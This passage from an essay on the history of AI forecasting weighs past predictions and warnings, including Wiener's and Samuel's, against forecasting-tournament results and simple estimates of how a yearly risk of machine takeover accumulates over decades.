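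Armer was just as uncertain about a different problem in 1970, and handled it better. The committee's staff had asked him what laws Congress should pass to protect privacy from computer data banks. He read every proposal he could find from the United States, Britain and Canada, and thought they were generally good. But he did not know what each would cost, and he gave up trying to choose between them. Instead, he proposed a government bureau that would publish an annual report, keep a register of data banks, pay for research and experiments, and draft laws. He also wanted Congress to pass one bill immediately, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The credit bureaus' association had endorsed it, so he presumed the bureaus had worked out what it would cost them. His only worry about passing it was that people might think they had dealt with the problem.

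Armer had an easier task than McCarthy, because data banks already existed and a bureau could inspect them. Still, his plan shows that people who don't know which rules to write can appoint somebody to find out. Michie's two-year study would have been a modest version of the same idea.

A proposal to wait should therefore say what event would end the waiting, who is watching for it, and how long the preparations would then take, which is easy to underestimate. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median answer as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May the research group METR reported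 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A government that had chosen three hours as its trigger, and expected AI to reach it late in the year, would have had only 18 days from the survey's opening to prepare.

### Too soon and too late

The most familiar errors of the period are the predictions by Simon, Good and Minsky that did not come true on time, but people who issued warnings also expected change too soon. Wiener expected automatic factories too early, and in a newspaper report from about 1950, reprinted by the blog Afflictor, he feared that they might help to bring a "decade or more of ruin and despair". Samuel's remark about the automatic factory in 1981 is a fair reply to that forecast.

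Forecasters could check their judgment by giving a range of dates with probabilities and scoring it afterwards, but few did. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* finds that old long-range forecasts rarely state how confident the forecaster was, and that people scoring them usually have no simple rule to compare them with. Forecasting tournaments solve both problems, but mostly over short periods. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, ran a well-known one from 2011 to 2015, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says its questions were generally about events less than a year away.

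The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that ran much longer. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes in national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

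The score is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Specialists averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for the others, but on borders there was no real difference between the specialists' 0.097 and the others' 0.092. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they studied.

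Specialists could still forecast well which countries would acquire nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. Given one random country that acquired the weapons and one that did not, their forecasts ranked the two correctly about 97 percent of the time, and the generalists' about 89 percent, according to figures in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. These results are encouraging, but only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries changed status. Nuclear weapons also spread slowly, and someone who only read newspapers could have guessed that Pakistan was more likely to acquire them than Sweden. Computers changed far more between 1955 and 1980, and there were no earlier machine takeovers to learn from.

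In a later tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) estimated the likelihood of threats to humanity and of many nearer events. Some questions were directly about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. The table gives the average chance each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

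| Result AI reached | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake to Simon's, and the group that forecast better on other subjects did worse on this one. The recurring error is therefore misplaced confidence about timing, in either direction. The caution many experts learned from the field's early failures was out of date by 2022.

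The specialists were also more worried about AI, but the tournament doesn't show that their worry was better founded. Across all 38 questions, accuracy had almost no relation to a person's view of long-term risk. The specialists also expected more progress than the superforecasters in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and those forecasts were less accurate. They may just have been more optimistic about technology, which happened to help them with AI.

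Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts. A smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 brought sceptics together with people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent, a smaller gap than two opposed camps might have expected.

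Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Samuel used roughly that rule when he expected the quiet years up to 1981 to continue. The rule scores well because most rare events don't happen in any given period, but it fails to predict the ones that do.

### Hindsight, selection and interest

A list of errors drawn up decades later may be distorted by hindsight, because the past looks more predictable once people know how it turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975. He told people how an obscure nineteenth-century war had ended and asked how likely each outcome would have seemed beforehand. People who had heard the ending rated it as more likely than people who had not.

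The evidence for these errors comes from a few dozen men, and Samuel is the example for more than one error. The sample also reflects hindsight, since people still read Wiener and Good because AI became powerful. If computers had stopped improving in 1985, historians would probably remember the two men, if at all, as examples of exaggerated fear. Nobody has counted the engineers of the 1950s who warned of dangers that never arrived.

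Tetlock and colleagues tested how much their results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts against hypothetical outcomes. The specialists' lead grew when Iran was assumed to have acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when a nuclear war was assumed to have occurred by then. Similarly, if one of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had ended in war, Samuel's comments would look absurd, although his reasoning would have been the same. It is fairer to judge an argument by what its author could have known. By that standard, much of what Samuel wrote about Wiener's hardware was reasonable, but his response to the later fears was not, because he had just described how quickly computers were changing.

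Interests can distort warnings as well as denials. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) argues that wealthy "doomsayers" hype hypothetical disasters and so neglect people alive today. This criticism has some merit, because a person who founds or funds an institute to study a danger has a reason to find the danger large. Even Michie's request for £4,000 depended on there being something to study. But motives can't settle the question, since the companies that sell AI have a far larger financial interest. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study had a career interest in proliferation, yet they exaggerated it less than outsiders did. This is only one small sample, but it is evidence against dismissing experts merely because they work on the danger they describe.

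### How much the quiet years prove

No machine has taken over, so Samuel may yet prove right about Wiener's fears. How much the record supports him depends on how large a danger he was trying to rule out. If the chance of a disaster is *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, and the chance of none is (1 − *f*)^*T*. The figures below use invented values of *f* and count years from Wiener's 1960 article.

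| Chance of disaster each year | Chance of no disaster by 1981 | Chance of no disaster by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 81% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 11% | 0.1% |

The absence of a machine takeover from 1960 through 1980 is strong evidence against a 1960 estimate that the risk was 1 in 10 a year. It is very weak evidence against an estimate of 1 in 100, because even at that rate there was about a four in five chance of no takeover before 1981. Yet a yearly risk of 1 in 100 adds up to a 63 percent chance over a century, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate.

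The table is also valid only if the danger stays the same from year to year. Wiener expected it to grow as machines learned more and acted faster. If he was right, most of the danger lay after 1981, and Samuel took reassurance from the years when a disaster was least likely.
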